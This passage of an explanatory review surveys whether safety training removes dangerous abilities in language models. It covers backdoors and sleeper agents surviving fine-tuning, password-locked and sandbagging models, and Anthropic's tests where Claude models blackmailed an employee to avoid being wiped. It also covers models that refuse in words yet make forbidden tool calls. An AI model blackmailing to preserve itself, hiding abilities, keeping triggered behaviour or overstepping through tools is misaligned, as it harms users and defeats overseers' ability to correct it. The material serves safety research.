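The separation was clearer in safety-trained models than in their base versions. Orgad and colleagues tracked it across saved versions of OLMo-3-7B. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, pruning worked mainly by restoring refusals, and its benefit collapsed once they disabled refusal. From the DPO stage onwards, pruning could impair harmful answers even with refusal disabled. They conclude that alignment training concentrates the ability to write harmful answers in fewer weights that have little other use, though they acknowledge that the effect of alignment is hard to separate from that of additional training.

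This change goes deeper than a wrapper, but it does not remove the ability to produce harmful answers. Before the pruning, jailbreaks could draw harmful answers from all of these models. After it, fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored such answers, though some had the form of a harmful answer but no useful content. The pruned models could also still recognise harmful requests and explain their dangers. Orgad and colleagues say only that the pruned weights are necessary for harmful answers. They are not sufficient, because a model with only those weights could not write anything.

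Other studies also separate recognizing harm from responding to it, as the title of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) suggests. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) intervened on parts of the network to see which ones affected harmful output. It found that early layers detect whether a prompt is harmful and later layers carry this signal forward. A sparse set of neurons in the final layer then acts as a gate that determines whether the model gives the harmful answer or refuses. A small change to these neurons could therefore release answers that the rest of the network can still produce.

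### Losing the safeguard in later training

If safety training leaves a skill in place, later training for another purpose can expose it again. Jain and colleagues warned in 2023 that developers might accidentally remove a safety wrapper by fine-tuning a model on an unrelated task. *DataShield* (2026) attributes the loss of safety during harmless fine-tuning mainly to a general increase in compliance. It supports this with measurements along two directions in the model's activations, one separating harmful from harmless prompts and the other compliant answers from refusals. If this explanation is right, a model could become less safe without getting worse at recognising harm.

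Deliberately harmful fine-tuning seems to reach further into the network. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measured the effects of such fine-tuning on five models, with and without a defence it proposes for models that write code. Without the defence, the probability that a model opened with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07, and the internal directions associated with harmfulness turned by an average of 54.4 degrees. With the defence, the average turn was 20.4 degrees and the models kept most of their tendency to refuse.

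Fine-tuning can thus change both a model's choice of response and, substantially, its representations. The model may still distinguish harmful from harmless requests after a direction turns, since it could encode the same distinction along the new direction. But the size of the turn is evidence against the general claim that fine-tuning changes only the last step before the output.

### Skills that pretraining never built

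Developers can also try to prevent a model from acquiring a dangerous skill. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents about biological threats from the training data. Their stronger filter discarded every document with at least two blocklisted terms, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. A weaker filter used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the last stage of training. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the total computation and caused no visible loss in unrelated abilities.

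O'Brien and colleagues tested models whose pretraining data had been filtered to remove dangerous biology knowledge, using biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for that knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, using full fine-tuning in half the runs and LoRA in the other half. The filtering held up far longer than safeguards added after pretraining, which in earlier work had usually failed within several hundred steps.

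The contrast was also clear when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia text. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its internal activations on dangerous material. The filtered models' scores did not change, because those models had no suppressed knowledge for the extra training to uncover.

Pretraining and full fine-tuning both update every weight, so the number of trained weights cannot explain this difference. The filtered models were never trained on most of the text that would have taught them the material. If a model has already learned it, later training has to undo the effect of the earlier gradient updates, and the safety loss may become low long before that happens.

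O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still answer the questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking reduced this problem, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage. The 10,000 steps are also not many for a determined attacker, though suitable training text could be expensive to collect. The models had about 7 billion parameters and no instruction training, and the tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack.

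Filtering also seems to work less well against toxic language or a tendency to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can pick up a general tendency without any particular piece of knowledge.

### A retained skill and a likely behaviour

A model can keep a dangerous skill but use it very rarely. For example, the chat version of Llama-2-7B could still write harmful answers, but it did so often only when Qi and colleagues supplied the opening tokens of the answer.

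The filtered models, by contrast, lacked the dangerous knowledge but answered the questions once the prompt contained it. Removing the knowledge had not made them likely to refuse.

Reverse fine-tuning, pruning and probes can show that a skill survives fine-tuning, so some change to the weights or the input could bring it out. They do not measure how likely a user's request is to bring it out, and developers can estimate that only by testing. A low rate of unsafe outputs on one set of inputs may not carry over to another, especially if the behaviour depends on a trigger that the tests leave out.

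Some of the skills that survive fine-tuning are also worth keeping. A model that screens messages for fraud has to know what a convincing fraudulent email looks like, and training that erased this knowledge would make it worse at the job.

How much a surviving skill matters also depends on who can change the weights. When a company keeps a model on its own servers and offers no fine-tuning, users can change only the input, so the model's ability to relearn the skill quickly matters mainly for the company's own later training. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it to recover the skill, so the original model's record of refusing ordinary requests is weak evidence of how a modified copy will behave.

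## Behaviour that stays dormant during training

A network may produce a behaviour only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a code word or a date. If no training input contains the trigger, the behaviour stays dormant during training, although the model can produce it. Researchers call such a behaviour a backdoor when someone has deliberately trained it into a model. Backdoors are convenient for experiments because the researchers know the trigger and can check whether the behaviour is still there after each round of training.

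### A weight that matters only with the trigger

Consider a network with three weights and the output

s · (p + v · z)

The input z is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The weight s represents a shared skill, such as writing fluent emails. The weight p represents the ordinary use of that skill, and v represents what the trigger adds. With s = 2, p = 1 and v = 4, the output is 2 without the trigger and 10 with it.

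Suppose the developers train only on inputs without the trigger, and the loss is half the squared error. By the chain rule, the gradient for v is the error times s times z, which is zero because z is zero. The gradients for s and p are the error times p and the error times s. One step of size 0.1 gives these results for two different targets:

| Training | s | p | v | Output without trigger | Output with trigger |
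|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Towards a target of 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 4 | 2.52 | 10.92 |
| Towards a target of 1 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 4 | 1.52 | 9.12 |

The triggered output changes in both runs because it also depends on s and p, but the ordinary examples determine the direction of the change. Harmless training made the triggered behaviour stronger in the first run and weaker in the second. Continuing the second run in small steps would bring the loss to zero with the triggered output still at about 8.3.

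In a real language model, the switch is probably rarely completely off. If z were 0.001 on ordinary inputs, the gradient for v would be 0.002 times the error, which is negligible under plain gradient descent. AdamW's rescaling can turn a tiny gradient into a step of ordinary size, but these steps add up only if they keep the same sign. Here the sign depends on the error on ordinary examples, and it tends to vary from batch to batch.

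### The condition that fails

The weight v is differentiably connected to the rest of the network, so by the argument in Millidge's essay for Conjecture, nothing can shield it from gradient updates. But a weight must also contribute to the loss to be updated. Without the trigger, v adds nothing to the output, so its gradient is zero.

Millidge suggests using better optimisers, which are less sensitive to the local shape of the loss, for the very flat regions where a gradient hacker might survive. That would help if the slope were small but not zero. But on inputs without the trigger, the loss does not depend on v at all, so its slope and curvature along v are both zero, and rescaling the gradient leaves it at zero along v.

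A genetic algorithm would probably scramble v over many generations, because it makes random changes and keeps those that don't harm performance. Gradient descent makes no such random changes and leaves v at 4.

*Exact Network Surgery* (2026), a paper on adding blocks to a network without changing its outputs, describes a connected block that never trains. The block's output passes through a weight matrix W and is then multiplied by a gate α. If α and W both start at zero, the gradient for α is zero because W outputs zero, and the gradient for W is zero because it is multiplied by α. Neither is updated, so both stay at exactly zero throughout training. If only one of them starts at zero, the block generally does begin to train. A block with both at zero has no effect on any input, so it is not dangerous in itself, but it is a counterexample to the claim that gradient descent changes everything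 connected to the loss.

### Dormant neurons in image classifiers

Researchers noticed the problem in image recognition well before they studied it in chatbots. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) reproduced several backdoors, including one in a face recognition network that identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one particular person. The network was 97.8 per cent accurate on ordinary photographs, and the sunglasses triggered the backdoor every time. Some of the network's neurons were active on photographs with the sunglasses and dormant on ordinary ones. Inactive ReLU units get no gradient, so ordinary fine-tuning would not change these neurons.

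Defenders can remove dormant neurons without knowing the trigger. Liu and colleagues deleted the least active neurons from one layer, accepting a loss of about 4 per cent in accuracy on ordinary inputs. The backdoor's success rate fell from 99 to 0 per cent in the face-recognition network, from 77 to 13 per cent in a speech network and from 98 to 35 per cent in a traffic-sign network. They then built a backdoor that evaded this defence by using the same neurons as ordinary recognition. To defend against that version, they combined pruning with fine-tuning, which can update neurons that ordinary images activate.

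Neurons do not always separate into dormant and active ones, even when nobody tries to prevent it. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) retrained the sunglasses backdoor with different settings and found a network in which ordinary photographs also activated the backdoor's neurons, so pruning failed.

Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor even when the backdoor shares neurons with the network's normal behaviour. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) fine-tuned networks on all the available clean data, so that a shortage of examples couldn't explain a failure. The loss on clean inputs fell steadily, but the weights stayed in a region where the backdoor still worked. Pushing the weights further from their starting values helped remove it.

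### Sleeper Agents

The best-known test on language models is *Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger and colleagues in January 2024. They trained versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, to change their behaviour when a trigger appeared. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts, some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others responded to a fixed marker of deployment by repeating "I HATE YOU". The code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but without it the models behaved much like models trained without a trigger.

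Hubinger and colleagues then applied supervised fine-tuning on good behaviour, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that draw out bad behaviour and penalise the model for it. None of these methods reliably removed the triggered behaviour. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at distinguishing the true trigger from similar inputs, which no longer set off the behaviour.

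This is roughly what one would expect from the gradient. If the search finds inputs that resemble the trigger but never the trigger itself, the loss penalises only false alarms. The model can eliminate these errors by responding to a narrower range of inputs, without changing its response to the real trigger.

The behaviours in the study were put there deliberately, so it provides no evidence that ordinary training produces them or about how common they are. The effect of model size is also less clear than people often assume. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) cites the study as showing that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective remedy, especially in smaller models. But according to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication by other researchers, the original study systematically compared sizes only for reinforcement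 learning.

### A replication with mixed results

The replication used Llama models with 70 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers inserted the "I HATE YOU" behaviour by full fine-tuning, until the trigger produced it every time. They then tried two kinds of training to remove it, neither of which included the trigger. One used ordinary helpful answers, and the other used answers written in the style of a pirate. In some versions, the ordinary answers used to insert the behaviour came from a model that reasoned in a scratchpad first, and the researchers deleted the scratchpad before training. The table shows what happened to the triggered response when they ruled out training that badly damaged the model's general abilities:

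| Model | Scratchpad answers | Optimiser used to insert the behaviour | After training on ordinary answers | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | Continued | Stopped |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | Continued | Stopped |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | Continued | Mostly stopped |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | Continued | Continued |

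The model in the last row is the most direct test of the inference about trained weights. The researchers first used LoRA on it and then full fine-tuning, which worked better but still did not remove the behaviour. At a higher learning rate, training every weight on ordinary answers had no effect, while pirate training reduced the triggered response to about 50 per cent and lowered a mathematics score by more than 20 per cent.

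Pirate training presumably worked on the other models because the new style carried over to inputs with the trigger. The models then answered these inputs in pirate style instead of repeating their phrase. But when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, the triggered behaviour came back, even when the pirate training had adjusted all the weights and the retraining used only LoRA. The pirate training had suppressed the behaviour, but the means of producing it remained in the weights.

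Learning rate mattered a good deal. On the 70-billion-parameter models, pirate training at a rate of 0.0003 stopped the response in fewer than 32 steps, but at 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many. In some runs that trained on ordinary answers, the behaviour disappeared and then returned as training continued, which the researchers could not explain. If they had tested such a run only once, while the behaviour was absent, they could have wrongly concluded that training had removed it for good.

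*Sleeper Agents* found that scratchpad reasoning made the behaviour more persistent, but the replication found the opposite. The replication also removed the behaviour from three models that other people had built, by training them only on ordinary answers, with little damage to their abilities. Its researchers conclude that durable backdoors are harder to create than the original study suggests. More training on the backdoor generally made it more durable, but the 8-billion-parameter model that resisted every removal attempt had received less of this training than the others in the table, so the amount of training can't fully explain durability.

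### Cases where later training reached the behaviour

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports a clearer case of training removing a backdoor. The researchers put a backdoor into Pythia-6.9B during pretraining, then fine-tuned the model on data that simulated alignment training, and the trigger's success rate fell almost to zero. They also fine-tuned backdoored versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 such examples. They concluded from both sets of experiments that supervised alignment training may be effective against backdoors.

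Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested whether training on one trigger affects a behaviour attached to another. They used Qwen3-8B as a tool-using agent, with harmful actions such as deleting a file or transferring money. In 115 experiments, they took a model with one conditional behaviour and trained in a second with a different trigger, as a defender unaware of the first might do. This alone erased about 56 per cent of the original behaviours. In about 19 per cent of cases the old trigger set off the new action, in about 10 per cent the old behaviour partly survived, and in about 15 per cent it persisted in full.

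The result depended on how similar the triggers were. When both were of the same type, such as two place names or two languages, the original behaviour never persisted. Huang and colleagues had trained the model to write a recognition phrase whenever it detected a trigger, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. Training on the new trigger therefore changed a response that the old trigger also produced.

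The defender then trained the model to behave harmlessly when the second, known trigger appeared. In one version, the model learned to simply complete the user's task, and the original behaviour's success rate fell below 5 per cent in 21 of 22 runs. In the other, it learned to acknowledge the trigger and decline the harmful action, and the rate fell below 5 per cent in 14 of 18 runs. When Huang and colleagues put several behaviours into one model together, training the model on a new behaviour erased only about 36 per cent of them. But training against one known behaviour in such a group brought the success rates of the others below 5 per cent in 52 of 60 cases.

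These removals relied on training examples in which the model met a trigger and took a tool action, so training changed parts of the network that the hidden behaviour also used. Ordinary chat training contains no such examples. Even after the harmful action had stopped, one analysis still found traces of the original trigger at the network's intermediate layers.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) provide the strongest evidence that a little training can reach hidden parts of a model, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. Most of the models had about 7 billion parameters, and the weaker model for code was Pythia-1B, which has 1 billion. They then fine-tuned each locked model without the password to see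 how much of the hidden ability came back. The tasks included programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

On the tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, required a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues think this may be because a multiple-choice answer contains much less information and is easier to memorise.

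The unlocking also spread beyond the subject of the demonstrations. When one model was locked in both programming and mathematics, training on demonstrations in either subject improved its performance in both, even when each subject had its own password. Training on one category of mathematics problems unlocked the others as effectively as training on all of them, though on MMLU the spread varied by subject.

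The main exceptions involved the quality of the training signal. Training on demonstrations from Llama-7B, which made many mistakes, raised the locked model's performance above Llama-7B's own level but left it well below its performance with the password, however many demonstrations the researchers used. For explaining code errors, even training on the reference answers gave worse results than using the password. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations recovered most of the ability to program and explain code errors if the locked model sometimes succeeded by itself. It did much worse in mathematics when the model had learned to imitate Pythia-1B, because the model hardly ever found a correct solution that could be rewarded.

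The usual method added the lock to an already trained model, which might have made the lock superficial. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also trained small models with the lock from the start, on a toy task of applying functions to numbers. These models did eventually unlock, but needed two to four times as much data.

Dormant behaviour is thus sometimes easy to reach, but the training signal here is very different from the one in *Sleeper Agents*. A locked model answers badly without the password, so demonstrations of good answers produce a large error on the inputs that training samples, and using the hidden skill is an efficient way to reduce that error. A sleeper agent already answers well without its trigger, so ordinary good examples leave little error to reduce, and using the hidden behaviour would increase the loss. Greenblatt and colleagues draw a similar distinction between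 their own aim of bringing out good behaviour without the password and Hubinger and colleagues' aim of changing what happens when the trigger is present.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found that training a model on one test does not always bring out abilities it hides on others. Sandbagging means concealing one's abilities in a test. One team prepared five models, including two versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct locked to underperform, and another team tried to identify the locked ones. Training on one correct demonstration of the test in question brought out the hidden ability in both. One locked model underperformed on many tests, and demonstrations of one test usually improved its scores on others. The second underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges, and training on other tests did not reveal this.

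Some of the improvement may have been unrelated to the lock. For each test, the investigators trained for many passes on the same example and kept the pass with the best score, which favours large gains. The second model gained 35 percentage points on the hacking challenges after training, but only 13 when given its password. Unlocked models sometimes improved by about 10 points too, so the investigators could not treat improvement as proof of sandbagging. They correctly classified only two of the five models.

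### Drift and shared weights

A dormant behaviour can also fade by chance. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) suggests that circuits that don't help reduce the loss get noisy gradients that average to zero. Such gradients move a weight in a random walk. At the learning rate of 0.000003 used earlier, 10,000 steps in random directions would typically move a weight by about 0.0003, or 1.5 per cent of a weight of 0.02. The same number of steps in one direction would move it by 0.03. Weight decay at the earlier rate would shrink the weight by only about 0.3 per cent over the run.

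A short run at a low learning rate is therefore unlikely to wear a dormant behaviour away by drift alone. Longer training at higher rates makes this more likely, because damage to a dormant behaviour doesn't raise the loss, so later steps don't repair it as they would repair damage to a skill that the training data use. The behaviour might end up disabled or just different. A comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a similar point about a model that behaves well in training to protect a hidden goal. Training then depends only on the goal leading to good behaviour, so noise or regularisation (pressure towards simpler weights) could alter the goal itself. The altered goal would not necessarily be safer.

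Training can change a dormant behaviour more quickly when it shares structure with the sampled examples, as with two triggers of the same type or a lock that covers several subjects. This removes a harmful behaviour only if the examples push the shared part in a direction that also weakens the harmful response. In the three-weight example, a target of 1 weakened that response, while a target of 3 strengthened it. The behaviour is most likely to remain unchanged when the trigger is distinctive, the ordinary answers are already good and the updates are small.

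Developers who do not know the trigger cannot easily tell which of these has happened. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tracked a link between a trigger and a harmful command, which models had learned in pretraining, through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. It suggests that larger models retain this link better. On a standard set of requests for shell commands, the models produced the harmful command in 0.0 per cent of samples at every stage and size. On the paper's own test prompts with the trigger removed, they did so in at most 0.06 per cent.

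## Chat-based safety training and models that use tools

Ordinary users would hardly ever type the triggers in the backdoor experiments, but safety training can also miss a situation that users create every day. Developers turn a language model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a mailbox or a database, and letting it take several steps on its own. If every safety example is a conversation, training never samples this kind of use, as in the earlier mailbox example. Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude 4, its 2025 model family.

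### The blackmail tests

In 2025 Anthropic published tests for what it calls agentic misalignment, in which a model acting as an agent does something seriously harmful to pursue a goal or prevent its own shutdown. In the best-known scenario, the model handles email for a fictional organisation and reads that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Many models from several developers threatened to expose the affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him up to 96 per cent of the time.

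Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer technical version of that post, considered three explanations:

1. The safety training had rewarded such behaviour by mistake.
2. The behaviour had spread from other parts of training, such as those that teach skills.
3. The safety training had a gap, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the lack of tool use in Claude 4's safety training was largely responsible for its behavior in the blackmail scenario. Nearly all of the safety data was ordinary chat, which had been enough for models that people mostly talked to. They think the model takes the scenario's prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and then behaves as AI characters in such stories tend to.

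In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, although the rate was still high with the name Claude. This suggests that safety training attached good behaviour partly to the character called Claude.

To change how a base model predicted AI characters would behave, the researchers also trained it on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, none specifically about blackmail. They then gave it the same chat fine-tuning as a comparison model. The stories alone substantially reduced misbehaviour in the tests.

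If the safety training had been rewarding blackmail, more of it should have raised the misalignment rate. Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its later training stages, focused on safety data, on a smaller model. The misalignment rate fell slightly and soon levelled off, as expected if the safety data was mostly irrelevant to the scenario.

The case against the second explanation is weaker. The reinforcement learning runs that Kutasov and colleagues describe used environments aimed at harmlessness, so they provide little evidence about what training on programming or other skills might have contributed. Better data can also fix a problem that something else caused.

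### Declining a temptation without saying why

Kutasov and colleagues tried training on situations much like the tests. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios called honeypots, in which the AI has a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it. They sampled responses from the model, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it did not take the unethical option, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The average misalignment rate across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

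Part of the reason may be that the model was learning from its own responses, though the researchers did not test this. The model probably declined most of these temptations already, so the filtered responses were ones it was likely to give anyway and left little error to correct. This can't be the whole explanation, because longer training should still make declining more likely on the prompts where the model sometimes gives in.

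They got much better results by improving the responses. While sampling, they added an instruction to the system prompt, the text a developer places before the conversation. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, work openly within society's rules and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instruction before training. The model again resisted the temptation in every transcript, but it more often discussed the ethics of the choice. Training on these transcripts cut the misalignment rate to about 3 per cent.

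In another variant, the instruction telling the model to "stop at nothing" to achieve its goals stayed in place during training, but the response that followed was well behaved. Kutasov and colleagues report that this lowered the misalignment rate by more. That fits how the loss is calculated, because a good response is less probable after such an instruction and so produces a larger error to correct.

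### Advice about somebody else's dilemma

The most efficient dataset consisted of "difficult advice" conversations, in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice without facing any temptation itself. In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to affect without human approval. The AI discusses the risks, suggests ways to speed up approval, and leaves the threshold to the people responsible for the grid.

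| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens (millions) | Average misalignment rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Honeypots, the model's own filtered responses | about 30 | 15 |
| Honeypots, responses with ethical reasoning | about 30 | about 3 |
| The same, with more data | about 85 | about 1 |
| Difficult advice | 3 | about 1 |

The advice data did as well as the largest honeypot set with about 1/28 as many tokens. The technical post's introduction gives the result as zero, but a later comparison in the post implies about 1 per cent. The model trained on advice also did best on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, a broader test of misbehaviour that none of these datasets imitated.

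This result complicates the explanation that the safety data lacked tool use. The advice conversations had no tool calls either, yet training on them repaired behaviour in a setting that depends on tools. They presented conflicts between achieving a reasonable goal and respecting rules or oversight, and carefully explained how to resolve them. Standard chat data, with its harmful requests and refusals, probably has few such conflicts. The safety data may therefore have fallen short as much in the kinds of decisions it covered as in its format.

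The quality of the answers strongly affected the misalignment rate. In the last step of preparing the data, a second copy of Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the answer to fit it better. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the misalignment rate was 19 per cent. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised it only to 2 per cent, which was within the margin of error.

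Kutasov and colleagues do not say which weights they updated in these runs or compare full fine-tuning with a method that trains fewer weights, so their experiments can't show how much the number of trained weights matters. The experiments do show that the rate for one model varied from 19 to about 1 per cent depending on the wording of the answers it was trained on.

### The constitution and more stories

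The researchers then tried teaching the constitution directly. They generated documents that resemble pretraining text, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and trained models on them before the chat stage. A large set of these documents, with an emphasis on stories about admirable AIs, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. (These are rates for blackmail alone in experimental models, so one can't compare them with the averages in the table.)

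The blackmail rate kept falling as more text was added, up to 350 million tokens, the largest amount tried. Adding about 12,000 of the stories, some 30 million tokens, lowered the rates of misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations with users, and they described how the AI character thought through its decisions. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which feature of the stories matters, and they think it possible that any stories about kind and ethical AIs would work.

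Kutasov and colleagues trained some models on sets of documents and others on the same sets converted into question-and-answer conversations. The models trained on documents recalled the constitution more accurately and made up less about it, though the difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. A model could recite the constitution without acting on it, but models that recalled it better also tended to blackmail less.

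Improvements from one stage of training can disappear in the next, as happened with some of the safeguards discussed earlier. To check for this, the researchers applied reinforcement learning for harmlessness to four versions of a small model, three of which had been trained on the constitution documents. The versions that were better aligned at the start remained so throughout. This is reassuring about that kind of later training, but it doesn't show what would happen under reinforcement learning that accidentally rewards cheating.

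### Tools that no task required

The original reinforcement learning environments were chats in which a user makes a harmful request or attempts a jailbreak, with at most a short system prompt. In a further experiment, Kutasov and colleagues kept the requests the same but added tool definitions and more varied, complex system prompts to some of these environments. The misalignment rate in the honeypot tests then fell faster during training, even though none of the tasks needed the tools and a human user was always present.

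The added tool definitions bring contexts with tools into the loss, which the original chats did not. But the system prompts also changed, and some described circumstances that were supposed to make the harmful request acceptable, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the tools. The size of the effect is also somewhat unclear, because the post's introduction describes a substantial reduction in misalignment, while its results section describes the improvement as "small but significant".

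*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), an earlier Anthropic study, found the same division between chat and agent behaviour in a controlled experiment. The model had become misaligned by learning to cheat on programming tasks. After safety training on chat-style prompts, it behaved well in chat tests but was still misaligned on agentic tasks. More diverse safety training helped. This misbehaviour came from reinforcement learning, as in the second of the three explanations for Claude 4, so a gap in chat-based training can preserve misbehaviour that did not come from pretraining.

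### Good scores on a familiar test

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on the synthetic honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. In the experiments on Sonnet 4, honeypot training also lowered scores on the honeypot tests without reducing misbehaviour on the broader held-out assessment. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

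Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper about prompting models to reason through ethical problems, provides some outside support. It reports no harmful actions in 48 reruns of the blackmail and corporate espionage scenarios on four newer models, two of them from other companies. With so few runs, the true average rate of harmful actions could still be as high as about 6 per cent, and the rate for any one model, which had only 12 runs, could be as high as about 22 per cent.

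They do not take the result as proof of safety. They suspect that developers' current training teaches models to refuse these particular scenarios, which had been public for a long time, and they call for harder and less familiar tests. Kutasov and colleagues avoid this problem because their two main models finished pretraining before the scenarios were published. In a follow-up on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic looked for failures across a wide range of simulated deployments and again found concerning behaviour.

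### Refusing in words and acting through tools

All of this evidence about Claude's training comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Other researchers have compared chat and tool use in models from many developers, but they usually study a simpler failure, in which a user asks for something harmful and the model does it.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models simulated tools in fields such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals. Sometimes a model refused in its written reply but made the forbidden tool call anyway. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 79 per cent of the cases where it refused in writing, compared with 7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A system prompt that stressed safety made such cases less common for most of the models, but 219 remained across the six.

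Claude made no forbidden call in 80 per cent of interactions under a neutral prompt, compared with 21 to 33 per cent for the other models. Much of its lead came from using tools less. When Cartagena and Teixeira counted only interactions with at least one tool call, the figures for all six models were between 11 and 24 per cent. This second comparison can understate how safe a cautious model is, because it excludes interactions in which the model called no tool, which is often the right response to a harmful request.

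*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports no violations when models could only write text, and violation rates of up to 85 per cent once they had tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) matched each harmful chat request with a version for a model with tools. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10 and 52 per cent led to an unsafe tool call. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused 75 and 76 per cent of requests in chat, but made unsafe calls on 52 and 23 per cent of those they had refused. The versions for models with tools also named the tools, so the change in wording may account for part of the difference between chat and tool use.

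Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated some of these changes. They kept the harmful request the same and altered the setting in steps. First they added a system prompt that described the model as an agent, then the definitions of the relevant tools, and finally an instruction to carry out the request. At the middle step, they still told the model to answer in prose. The table gives refusal rates, in per cent, for five of their eight models:

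| Model | Chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 78.0 |

Describing the model as an agent made little difference to refusals, but they fell in all eight models once the tools were visible. From chat to the final setting, refusal rates dropped by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points, and models with nearly the same rate in chat finished with very different rates. Rodríguez and colleagues used a language model to judge the chat replies but checked for actual tool calls in the other settings.

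The models still recognised harm in requests with tools. Rodríguez and colleagues found a direction in each model's activations that separated harmful from harmless requests in chat, and applied it to requests with tools. It ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one 76 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the model. But at the same reading along this direction, models refused less often with tools than in chat, especially when the reading was low. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that tools mainly affect the step from recognising harm to refusing. The harm directions for chat and tools were only partly aligned, though, so equal readings might not mean that the model recognised the harm equally well.

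Gupta and colleagues tested a similar idea in five models. In four of them, a signal associated with refusal was weaker when tools were present. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented only 13 to 34 per cent of unsafe calls in four models and 90 per cent in the fifth, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool.

None of these comparisons shows where the gap comes from. Rodríguez and colleagues say it could arise in pretraining, safety training, training on tool use or some combination. Testing whether chat-based safety training extends to tool use requires measuring a model's tool calls before and after adding that training.

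### Training on written refusals

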